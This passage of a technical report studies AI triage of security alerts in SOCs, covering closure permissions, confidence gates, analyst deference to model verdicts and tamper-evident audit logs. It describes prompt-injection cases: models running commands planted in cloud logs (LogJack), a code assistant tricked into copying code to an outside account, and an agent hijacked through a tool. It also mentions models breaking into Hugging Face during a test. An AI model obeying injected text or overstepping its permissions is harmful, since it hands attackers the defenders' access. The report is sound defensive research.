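The table ranks seven permissions roughly by the harm that misuse could do. The examples come from the payroll case, in which a thief uses the accountant's password.

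| Permission | Possible misuse | How people would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Read telemetry | Details of the accountant's trip leak | Perhaps never |
| Score an alert | The thief's sign-in gets a low score | An analyst may still open the alert |
| Reorder the queue | The alert sinks to the bottom | An analyst may reach it too late |
| Close an alert | No analyst sees the thief's sign-in | From another alert, or from the missing money |
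| Suppress a whole rule | Unknown devices stop raising alerts for every account | From a drop in alert counts, or from the missing money |
| Isolate a machine | The payroll server goes offline on payday | From its users, within minutes |
| Disable an account | The analyst investigating the theft can't log in | From her, within minutes |

Isolating machines and disabling accounts do the most immediate damage, but the people affected complain and somebody can usually reverse the action quickly. Suppressing a rule can do more harm over a year, because nobody complains about an alert that never appeared. Reading data is riskier if the program can also send data out of the company.

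The permissions also overlap, because a model that is only allowed to score alerts can in effect close them if the router closes every alert that scores below 0.15.

### Why closing an alert is a security decision

Closing an alert means that nobody will respond to the activity, even though it deletes nothing and somebody can reopen the alert later. If the model closes the alert about the thief's sign-in, the thief keeps his access to the payroll system, just as he would if an analyst had studied the alert and decided not to act.

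The Australian Signals Directorate's guide *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, approved in advance and reversible. Closing an alert is reversible in principle, but someone first has to discover that the closure was wrong, and they would most likely have discovered that from the alert itself.

### What models did when they could close anything

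Canale's simulation study measured the harm from giving models this permission without a closure policy. In 36 hours of simulated activity, the fusion stage detected 39 of 73 attacks. The pipeline then closed any alert that the model labelled benign with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more. The table also includes three variants with some protection or extra tools.

| Who could close alerts | Alerts about attacks closed | Detected attacks lost, out of 39 | False positives left a day |
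|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Flash-Lite | 31 of 59 | 17 | 2.7 |
| Flash-Lite, with limits on confidence and risk | 17 of 59 | 11 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 4 | 21 of 59 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals sent straight to analysts | 22 of 59 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 4, investigating with tools | 18 of 46 | 9 | 9.3 |

When allowed to close alerts without restriction, the two models removed about 90% of the false positives but also lost 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. At that rate, a SOC that detected ten attacks a year would lose three or four of them. Its analysts would not notice the loss from the queue alone, which would seem to have improved. With Gemini 4, the share of alerts in the queue that were real rose from 57% to 88%.

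The number of wrongly closed alerts doesn't show how many attacks were lost either. Gemini 4 on its own closed 21 alerts about attacks and lost 12 attacks. When severe signals bypassed it, it closed 22 such alerts but lost 9 attacks. In Canale's complete pipeline, tested on three simulated worlds, it closed 109 alerts about attacks and lost no attacks.

The numbers diverge because an attack stays visible as long as one of its alerts is open. If an attack has k alerts and the model closes each with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of losing the attack is

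qᵏ.

Gemini 4 closed 21 of 59 alerts about attacks, so q, the chance that it closes such an alert, is about 0.36. If closures were independent, the chance that it closes every alert about an attack would be 36% for an attack with one alert, 13% with two and under 2% with four. Real closures aren't independent, since one misleading explanation may fit every alert about the same attack, so these figures probably understate the risk for attacks with several alerts.

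To count lost attacks, a SOC needs a list of the attacks that happened. Canale's simulator provides one, but a real SOC knows for certain only about attacks it has staged or later discovered. It would therefore have to run harmless test attacks through the live pipeline and check that each leaves at least one alert open.

### A policy that decides before the model

Canale's complete pipeline limits the model's power in four steps:

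1. Rare and severe signals go straight to an analyst.
2. Fusion raises an alert when the risk of an account, machine or other entity reaches 0.7. If the risk is 0.9 or more, the alert goes to an analyst and the pipeline doesn't call the model.
3. For the remaining alerts, the model returns a verdict and a confidence.
4. The pipeline closes the alert only if the verdict is "benign" and the stated confidence is at least 0.9. Otherwise the alert goes to an analyst.

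In the earlier example, an odd sign-in and an unknown program, each with a weight of 0.5, gave the accountant a risk of 0.75. The model could close that alert. If a third signal with a weight of 0.7 arrived, her risk would rise to

1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.925,

and the alert would go to an analyst whatever the model might have thought of it.

The first two steps left 25 of the 127 detected attacks for Gemini 4 to judge, and it missed none of them.

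Canale's own comparison suggests that the policy contributed less to this result than he claims. Without the limits on risk and confidence, Gemini 4 would have lost four of the 127 attacks and removed another 2.5 false positives a day. Better detection made a larger difference. In one world, the pipeline kept 37% of all attacks when Gemini 4 received alerts from simple fusion and 67% when the alerts came from tuned fusion over linked accounts and machines, with the same number of false positives.

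The limits matter more when the model is worse. One local model missed 15 of the 25 attacks that the policy let it judge, and it might well have missed many of the other 102 if it had judged those too.

Canale then froze the design and tested it on three new worlds. The pipeline kept 57% of the attacks, compared with 61% before, and this time Gemini 4 lost four that the detectors had found. Two of the four were of types that Canale had left out when tuning the rules.

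New types of attack caused a much bigger problem earlier in the pipeline. On the first three worlds, the detectors found 113 of the 128 attacks of the types used for tuning (88%) but only 14 of the 81 others (17%). The remaining 67 don't count as lost attacks because the detectors never found them, and no closure policy could have changed that. A SOC therefore has to report missed attacks alongside lost ones.

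A closure policy can also reserve some types of alert for people, as the accountant's company does with payroll. When Canale tested his small local models on attack types missing from their training data, the use of emergency access when there was no incident accounted for 25 of the 30 wrong closures after one round of supervised training, and ten of the 11 after two. Reserving that type for people would have prevented most of these mistakes. The right type is easier to choose in hindsight, but emergency access is an obvious candidate because few people use it and it gives them broad access. A cautious SOC would start with a short list of types the model may close, and add a type only after testing the model on it.

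### Why the model's confidence is a weak gate

The policy relies on two similar-looking numbers, risk and confidence. A fixed formula calculates the risk from the detectors' signals. The model writes the confidence the same way it writes the rest of its answer, so the number need not match how often the model is right.

Flash-Lite's mistakes show that a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. With no restrictions, it wrongly closed 31 alerts about attacks. When Canale required a confidence of at least 0.9 and a risk below 0.9, 17 of the 31 stayed closed, so the model had stated a confidence of 0.9 or more in at least 17 wrong answers.

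Canale also calculated Brier scores, which measure how well stated probabilities match what happened:

B = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the stated confidence for answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that always stated 0.5 would score 0.25, even though its confidence carried no information. Flash-Lite scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. A model that always stated 0.9, as Canale's fine-tuned ones did, would also score 0.25 if it was right 70% of the time, since

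0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

An attacker's cover story can also raise a model's confidence in a wrong verdict, because the same text influences both.

The risk score is a better gate because an attacker can't change it with a well-chosen sentence. But it isn't a probability either, and it falls when a rule fires often, so someone can lower it by triggering the rule repeatedly. Canale suggests calculating a confidence outside the model's text, for example from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on alerts the model hasn't trained on, but he didn't test this.

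### The confused deputy

Permission checks usually establish whether the program taking an action has the right to take it. A confused deputy is a program that has the right but uses it on behalf of somebody who doesn't.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical company that lets an AI agent approve purchases. The agent has broad access to the company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests through it. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. The logs record only normal activity by a trusted agent.

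Mandiant's testers did something similar to a real system, according to Help Net Security. They convinced an internal assistant that managed a company's code that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and gave it an access token for an outside account they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive code to that account. It was allowed to read the code, and the outside website was on the approved list, so neither control stopped it.

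In the payroll case, the model has permission to close alerts and the thief does not, so he could use the model's permission by writing browser text that causes it to close an alert.

A common remedy is to check the requester's permissions. This would help in another of the Directorate's examples, where an insider asks a software-update agent to delete the firewall logs as well. The agent could refuse if he isn't allowed to delete logs. The check doesn't help against the thief, who makes no request and whose text arrives in a record that the model has to read. The SOC therefore has to limit what the model can do after reading text from a stranger, however reasonable it seems.

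### Commands planted in cloud logs

LogJack, a benchmark from April 2026, tests what happens when an agent that reads such text can also run commands. Shah wrote 42 log entries and error reports of five kinds and stored them in a real cloud account. Thirty-two contained a planted command, often presented as the official fix for an error, and ten were harmless. Eight models acting as debugging assistants investigated each entry five times. The test software intercepted every command before it could run.

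The table shows the results in per cent. For the first two columns of figures, the instructions allowed the model to fix problems. For the third, the model was instructed to report its findings without fixing anything. The last column covers the harmless entries, with fixes allowed.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued the planted command when told to fix nothing | Issued a dangerous command on harmless entries |
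|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 30.0 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 0.6 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 3.3 70B, which did worst, is an older model. It also issued dangerous commands on 44% of the harmless entries, so it would be risky to use even without an attacker.

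Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command, and it recognised the injection in 72% of trials. But in 19% of trials it issued a different dangerous command. It never did so on the harmless entries, so the planted text probably influenced it. The evidence is less clear for Claude Opus 4.6, which issued dangerous commands about as often on harmless entries as on planted ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address, and issued the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

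Telling the models not to fix anything worked well for seven of the eight models. Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials, because it had been asked not to use its tools but still had access to them. An agent without those tools couldn't have issued the command, however often it was persuaded to try. A SOC that wants a model to leave payroll alerts open should put that rule in the router as well as in the prompt.

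Filters for injected text hardly helped. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 planted entries, Google's caught none, and an open-source filter caught one but also flagged a harmless entry. Amazon's doesn't inspect text that arrives through tools. According to Shah, the filters detected the same text when it wasn't surrounded by timestamps and error messages.

Shah recommends a fixed rule outside the model that lets it read freely, blocks changes to access rights, and sends other changes to a person for approval, but he didn't test it. His agents were debugging rather than doing triage, and they could issue any command, which many real products don't permit. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a triage model would wrongly isolate a machine. His results do show that a model can recognise an attack and still act dangerously, so a SOC can't rely on detection instead of limiting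 the model's permissions.

### Isolating machines automatically

Speed is the main reason to let a model act. A thief may need only minutes in the payroll system, and an analyst may not open the alert until morning.

Canale compared the two approaches by feeding a model's verdicts on the 73 attacks into a simulated response system. In one version, a person reviewed all 76 alerts a day, with delays that reflected working hours. In the other, the system immediately isolated an account or machine if the model classified the alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts that the model classified as benign and sent the rest to a person.

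| | A person reviews every alert | The model acts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain them | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic system was faster, but contained about half as many attacks. It also took 16 actions a day, two of which disrupted harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an emergency. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this to 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrong on average. The share of wrong actions fell only from about 13% to 9%, which is more evidence that stated confidence is a weak basis for deciding when a system may act on its own.

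The comparison combines two permissions, because the automatic system could both close alerts and isolate machines. Canale didn't test a system that isolated machines automatically but left every other alert to people. Such a system might keep much of the speed and miss fewer attacks.

He concludes that automatic action suits only the few cases where confidence is high and a mistake does little harm. In the payroll case, the pipeline could end the suspicious session and require a new sign-in with a second factor. If the accountant really is in the hotel, she loses a minute, whereas disabling her account could stop her from paying the staff. It would also make sense to cap automatic actions per hour and to exclude the payroll server and the analysts' accounts, so that an attacker couldn't use the SOC's response to shut down the company or lock out its defenders.

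### What official guidance recommends

The joint guidance, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May, advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. By that standard, few SOCs could let an agent close alerts at all. For agents that do go into use, it recommends several controls that suit a triage pipeline:

- A person approves actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse.
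- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in it.
- A central service checks the agent's permissions at every request, since a check made only at start-up may be out of date.
- Agents can't change their own permissions.
- The system holds any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's guide for defenders is more encouraging, and describes a SOC that gradually comes to trust an AI platform to suppress false positives. The example doesn't explain how the SOC would learn that the platform had suppressed a real attack, which is the danger Canale measured. However, the guide's questions for vendors cover false-negative rates from real operations, which technical controls mark where the AI can't operate, who can change its prompts and tuning, and whether the customer can restrict it or switch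 it off. A SOC should get specific answers for each of the seven permissions before it buys such a product, because "human oversight" in a brochure could mean approval of each closure or a monthly report.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that agents could greatly help defenders. It advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards improve.

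US standards are at an earlier stage. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 on a preliminary Cyber AI Profile. One of its three subjects is AI-enabled defence, and the National Law Review reports that this part stresses human oversight. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. By May, NIST (2026) had received more than 500 responses to its questions about agent security, and it plans to use the responses in a set of controls for AI agents. Its current incident response guide does not assume that defenders use AI, according to NIST's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*.

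The Australian and joint documents give sensible principles, but neither sets a risk limit for closing alerts or an acceptable rate of missed attacks, so each SOC has to choose its own.

### Who may change the rules

Limits on the model do little good if one person can remove them. Four powers over the pipeline are especially sensitive:

| Power | How a dishonest insider could hide a payroll theft | A check by somebody else |
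|---|---|---|
| Editing suppression rules | Exempt sign-ins from hotel networks | A colleague approves the exemption, which expires after a set time |
| Moving thresholds | Raise the closure limit from 0.15 to 0.40 | A colleague tests the new limit on old attacks |
| Relabelling alerts | Mark earlier thefts as benign | A colleague reviews labels that change from malicious to benign |
| Retraining and approving a model | Train on the false labels and sign the result | Somebody who didn't train the model tests and signs it |

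An insider who can change the labels, train the model, remove awkward cases from the test and approve the result can do all four without a colleague checking the work. So can a thief who steals his password. If the insider holds only one of these powers, whoever holds the next may discover what he did. For example, if he changes the labels, the colleague who tests the new model may notice that it misses old payroll thefts.

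Security specialists call the remedy separation of duties. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for agents, with separate roles for reading, coordinating and acting. The case for applying it to staff is at least as strong, because staff can change the rules that bind the agents. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of stealing a given employee's account. If a change needs two particular employees, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing both accounts in a year is 0.04%. The real benefit is smaller because one phishing email could compromise both accounts. Two people are also more likely to notice an honest mistake.

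Suppression rules need the most care because they are so useful. In Canale's simulation, exceptions for particular rules on particular accounts and machines cut false positives from 4,310 to 62 a day, but the share of attacks the rules found also fell from 69% to 60%. No SOC would give up such a large reduction in false positives, so banning exceptions won't solve the problem. A SOC can keep each exception as narrow as possible, since silencing a rule for one backup account hides far less than silencing it for the whole company.

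A small SOC can't give every power to a different person, and even the nine-member team at NCSA would struggle to do so on every shift. At a minimum, nobody should approve their own change. That may be impossible when only one analyst is on duty overnight and a faulty rule is producing thousands of alerts. The analyst should then be able to silence the rule alone for a few hours, after which it switches back on unless a colleague has agreed to extend the exception.

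## Does analyst review catch the model's mistakes?

Analysts can correct the model's mistakes only in the alerts routed to them. Sophos's system closed about 1.9 million alerts in six months, and analysts normally saw only a sample of those.

Review can also fail for the alerts that analysts do see. An analyst may defer to the model's verdict, judge less carefully after hours of false alarms, or read the model's summary without opening the logs.

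### What the early studies measured

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 SOC practitioners for *99% False Positives* (2022), before language models were common in SOCs. Ndichu and colleagues cite the study for the view that a steady stream of false alarms worsens analysts' judgement. Analysts cope by silencing whole rules, skimming alerts by severity and relying too much on a tool's severity score. The interviews recorded what practitioners believed about their work and did not count the attacks they missed.

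In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. As the practitioners hand more work to the models, they worry less about false alarms and more about missing attacks because people trust the output.

Two studies from the years in between measured behaviour. In one, Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its own Security Copilot with 149 novices, who worked faster and more accurately with the assistant. However, a higher average is weak evidence of what people do when the assistant is wrong.

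The other, *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), is a field study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. Most of its authors work for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and one for the security company eSentire. The analysts mainly used the model to interpret telemetry and improve their writing, and 31% of the questions were about what a command does. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* adds that the analysts preferred to get evidence and context for their own decisions. That is a sensible way to use a model, but we can't tell from a log of questions whether the analysts then missed an attack.

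### A trial with planted mistakes

The most useful experiment also comes from Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside security analysts sorted emails that Microsoft's staff had reported as possible phishing. Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and explanation, and a control group of 52 saw neither.

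The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue included one phishing email with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict, each with a plausible explanation. The table shows people's error rate on each kind of email, in per cent.

| The email and the agent's verdict | Errors by people who saw the verdict | Errors by the control group |
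|---|---|---|
| Phishing, correctly called malicious | 12 | 18 |
| Harmless, correctly called not malicious | 14 | 35 |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54 | 48 |
| Phishing, wrongly called not malicious | 46 | 17 |

A false "malicious" verdict from the agent made little difference, but a false "not malicious" verdict nearly tripled the share of people who missed the phishing email. Analysts seem to have checked the agent's "malicious" verdicts but accepted its "not malicious" ones.

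The analysts had some reason to accept the model's "not malicious" verdicts. Bono had told them, correctly for their queue, that about 95% of these verdicts were right. A correct answer earned four points for a phishing email and one for a harmless email. Without other evidence, agreeing with such a verdict therefore earned 0.95 points on average, and disagreeing earned 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. However, a SOC that pays analysts to check these verdicts wants them to find the 5% that are wrong.

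The order of the emails may explain some of the difference. People who saw the verdicts got the emails marked malicious first, so the planted miss came later, among emails that were nearly all harmless. The control group got the emails in random order. A third group of 59 people got the sorted order without the verdicts. Its results could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report how often this group missed the planted email.

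Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it labels harmless, because people who review them mostly agree with the agent and so add little. Yet 54% of the people who saw a false "harmless" verdict still caught the phishing email. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, of which 119 are phishing, and the agent catches 80% of the phishing emails. If 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct, it labels 881 emails harmless, including 24 phishing emails. At 1.8 minutes each, reviewing all 881 would take about 26 hours. (Bono's table labels the times as seconds, but its totals are correct only if they are minutes.) At the 54% rate, reviewers would catch about 13 of the 24, or one for every two hours of work. A company that has lost money to phishing might consider this worth the time.

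The trial also leaves some doubt about Bono's claim that closing these emails automatically does not reduce protection. With an agent that catches 80% of phishing, the team would catch 70%, compared with 79% for people working alone. Adjusting for experience narrowed the gap to four percentage points, which could be due to chance. But Bono had asked whether the gap would stay within about three points, and the trial was too small to establish that.

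Microsoft was again testing its own product, and phishing emails are only one kind of alert. Still, this is the only SOC study described here that counts attacks people missed after seeing a wrong verdict.

Research in other fields suggests that experts defer less to AI than the general public does. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of deference when experts did realistic versions of their own work than when online workers judged unfamiliar cases. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy had about 61% lower odds of following wrong AI advice than the general public, after adjustments for age, sex and other differences. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task, so expertise evidently doesn't remove the problem.

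### Deference in a working SOC

Banstola, Irving and colleagues built an AI assistant for a university's SOC after two of the researchers had joined the SOC as analysts (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). The assistant investigated alerts and drafted reports but could not close tickets. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, mostly between May and July 2026, and reused at least part of its text in 91% of them.

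Analysts kept the assistant's verdict less often, in 67% of tickets. Banstola and colleagues take such changes as a sign that the analysts were not trusting the assistant blindly. They cite an analyst who asked where a suspicious domain had come from and discovered that the model had invented it.

Most of the changes were towards benign, though. Analysts changed seven verdicts from malicious to benign and none from benign to malicious. Of the 40 alerts the assistant called uncertain, they closed 26 as benign and raised two to malicious. The paper's totals imply that they also accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. The assistant may have been right every time, but nobody independently checked the verdicts, so the study can't show whether its drafts were good or analysts trusted them too much. The results fit Bono's finding that people question alarms more than reassurances.

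Analysts made many of the changes using information the assistant didn't have. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts concerned a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Students at this university often use the tool, but an analyst at a bank would probably judge the same alert differently. Analysts also deleted the assistant's statements of uncertainty from 26 final reports, so a later reader would see more certainty than the investigation justified.

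### Fatigue and false alarms

An analyst who distrusts the model can still miss an attack because she is tired. Ndichu and colleagues define one part of alert fatigue as the fall in accuracy during a shift:

ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t),

where Q(t) is the share of alerts an analyst judges correctly after t hours. If she gets 90% right at the start and 80% after six hours, ΔQ is ten percentage points. A SOC can't calculate this from its ordinary records, because it doesn't know the right answer to most alerts.

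*Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on analysts, cites earlier research in which people performed worse when real events were rare and false alarms were frequent. It also notes that few such experiments exist in security. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes one in which researchers planted attacks and compared two SOC configurations that differed only in the number of irrelevant alerts. The researchers expected analysts with fewer irrelevant alerts to be better at identifying attacks, but no better at investigating them.

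That expectation is plausible, and if it is right, filtering also helps people judge the alerts that remain. But the comparison can't separate the effects of tiredness from those of lack of time. It also kept every alert about a planted attack, whereas a real filter sometimes removes one.

Time pressure may also make deference more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but under pressure their estimates were further from the true value.

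### Reading a summary in place of the evidence

Summaries save time by leaving things out, but they may leave out the attack. Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that study, summaries that a model wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors, even without the kind of injected text that corrupted summaries in the Watchtower study.

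In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) tested how much a verdict depends on access to the logs. They took two half-hour periods of web server logs, one with an attack and one without, and for each they invented an alert with only the text "Suspicious behaviour".

In the simple version, four language models received the alert and an overview of the network events: totals, the most common detection rules and the busiest addresses. In the full version, a model chose queries from a fixed set, could add one of its own, and searched the text logs for keywords. A second call to the model summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict. Each model ran 100 times on each period. The cells show the percentages of malicious, uncertain and benign verdicts, in that order.

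| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, with queries | No attack, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 99 / 1 | 94 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 10 / 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 0 / 100 | 81 / 15 / 4 | 0 / 48 / 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 65 / 35 | 95 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 14 / 85 |

No model recognised the attack from the overview alone, but with the queries the models recognised it 93% of the time on average. According to the paper's text, the models called the attack benign when they saw only the overview, but its figures show that 264 of the 400 verdicts were "uncertain". In a SOC, the uncertain verdicts would go to an analyst, while the 136 benign verdicts would close the alert.

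GPT-5-mini was the best at recognising the attack but called every harmless case uncertain, even with the queries. Since it never returned "benign", a person would still have to review every false alarm. Eilertsen and colleagues rightly argue that avoiding wrong verdicts matters more than reducing uncertainty, but a model that closes no cases can at most shorten each investigation.

The full version of the workflow in Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* could search the sign-in logs, where it found 286 failed attempts on one user's account. The overview covered only network events, so an analyst who received only the overview would have lacked that evidence. The article nevertheless treats the data as the same and attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model.

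The study covers only one attack, so running it 400 times measures how consistent the models are but gives little evidence of how they would handle other attacks. The models were also small or old even when the paper came out. The study is better evidence for giving reviewers the logs than for any particular detection rate.

### What a sample of closed alerts can show

A SOC can partly overcome the structural limit by having people review a random sample of closed alerts. Suppose they check 3,000 closures and find no missed attack. If the true share of missed attacks among closures is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

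p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size. Over 1.9 million closures, 0.1% means that a perfect result from a fairly large sample still allows for about 1,900 wrongly closed alerts about attacks. The true number may be zero, but the sample can't establish that.

A stricter guarantee quickly requires an impractical amount of review. If ten of the 1.9 million closed alerts had been closed wrongly, the SOC would have to check 26% of all closures, about 490,000, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that would take about 41,000 hours.

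The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every attack in the sample. If they recognise only a share s, the upper bound becomes roughly

3 / (3,000 × s).

In Bono's trial, people who saw a false "not malicious" verdict caught 54% of the phishing emails, and people who saw no verdict caught 83%. Using these rates for s raises the bound from 1,900 to about 3,500 and 2,300 respectively. The rates for other alerts will differ, but hiding the model's verdict from people who check the sample takes almost no effort and probably makes the check more reliable.

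Rare alert types need their own samples. Suppose 1,900 of the 1.9 million closures concern emergency access to the payroll system. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about three of them. Even if half of the 1,900 were attacks, the sample would miss all of those attacks about 22% of the time. If people instead checked 300 closures of this type and found no attacks, the upper bound on the share that were attacks would be about 1%, or 19 alerts. Sophos takes equal shares from each category for a similar reason. For a type with only a few dozen closures, reading them all is simpler.

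### Four ways to improve review

A SOC can hide the model's verdict until the analyst has recorded her own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first made people less likely to over-rely on AI advice. However, people who decide first can still change a correct answer after seeing the advice. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made an estimate before they saw the advice, and in 67 of 560 assessments the advice led them to move it across a threshold that matters for diagnosis. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. A SOC could keep the first answer and send disagreements to a colleague. It should also expect more false alarms, since Bono's control group wrongly flagged 35% of ordinary harmless emails. No trial seems to have tested this order of work in a SOC.

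None of these studies tested a second reviewer for risky closures, such as those involving payroll. If each reviewer missed 46% of the attacks that the model called benign, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss 21%. If the model's verdict were hidden and each reviewer missed 17%, both would miss about 3%. The real benefit would be smaller because mistakes overlap: a phishing email that convinces one person will often convince another. It would shrink further if the second reviewer could see the first one's answer.

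Two studies give some support for using planted test alerts to measure review. The SAIBERSOC experiment tested whether planted attacks could reveal a small change in a SOC's configuration, and Bono used planted verdicts to measure deference. A SOC could estimate s by mixing known attacks into the sample of closures and counting how many its reviewers find. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If reviewers find 25 of 30 planted attacks, the observed rate is 83%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 65% to 94%. The planted cases also have to resemble real ones, or analysts will learn to recognise the tests. Regular tests might also keep analysts more alert, but neither study examined that.

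Explanations help only under some conditions. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. The explanations Bono planted were fluent and plausible but wrong. In a 2,784-person experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra work.

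Banstola and colleagues supported their assistant's explanations with screenshots of each lookup. The language model couldn't produce images, so analysts could trust that the results shown were genuine. Analysts used the assistant on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 afterwards. The study measured use rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the screenshots helped analysts catch mistakes. The assistant and the analyst can also draw opposite conclusions from a genuine result. In five tickets, they disagreed about how much an address's clean reputation should count against a rule that had matched malicious traffic.

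## Can a past decision be reconstructed and attributed?

Suppose a thief signs in to the payroll system at 02:14 on 3 March with the accountant's password. He has copied the company's standard browser text, so the resulting alert scores 0.12 and the pipeline closes it. On 3 September, an auditor finds three fake employees on the payroll and traces them to that sign-in. The company must establish what closed the alert, on what evidence and under whose authority. No analyst saw the alert, so the answer depends on what the pipeline saved in March.

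### The record for one alert

The table lists the fields the company would need, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry for the 02:14 alert | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input as seen | Unknown device, hotel network, country new to the account, standard browser text | Which facts reached the scorer |
| Feature values | Unfamiliar browser: 0. Wrong passwords: 0 | Why the score was 0.12 |
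| Versions | Model "triage-7", its feature code, threshold 0.15 | Whether this was the approved model |
| Policy result | "Reserve payroll alerts for people": suspended at 01:50. "Close below 0.15": applied | Why the payroll rule didn't prevent the closure |
| Verdict | 0.12, closed at 02:14:09 | What happened, and when |
| Cited evidence | None, because the scorer is a classifier | What a language model claimed to rely on |
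| Acting identity | The router's service account | Which program closed the alert |
| Later changes | 09:10: label "benign" from the account "soc-shift" | Whether anyone confirmed or reversed the closure |

For a language model, the full prompt replaces the feature values, and the record should also include the model's settings and its unedited answer.

Investigators can't reliably rebuild the input from the original logs. By September the accountant may have a new laptop and the hotel's address may belong to another network, so enriching the old sign-in again would produce a different alert. Sophos's system also relies on counts of recent decisions, and those counts change within minutes. The pipeline therefore has to save the values it uses when it makes each decision.

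*Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents with signed permissions, saves the outcome of each decision, the exact version of the permissions, and the result of every condition it checked. A SOC should also save the result of every condition. If the record contained only the rule that closed the alert, a reader could not tell that a payroll rule existed and that somebody had suspended it.

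Storage is a minor problem if the pipeline merges signals first. If each event takes up one kilobyte, the events that Canale's pipeline passes to the model would take up about 400 megabytes over six months, compared with 78 gigabytes for all the telemetry.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

Somebody may want to alter this record, such as the thief or an insider who helped him. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing one entry affects all the later ones. If rᵢ is the content of entry i, its hash is

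hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, i, rᵢ),

where H is a standard hash function. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and logs the actions of AI agents, builds its log this way. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:50, night analyst suspends the payroll rule | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 02:14, router closes the accountant's alert | a41f | 7c2e |
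| 3 | 02:31, router closes an alert about a printer | 7c2e | e093 |

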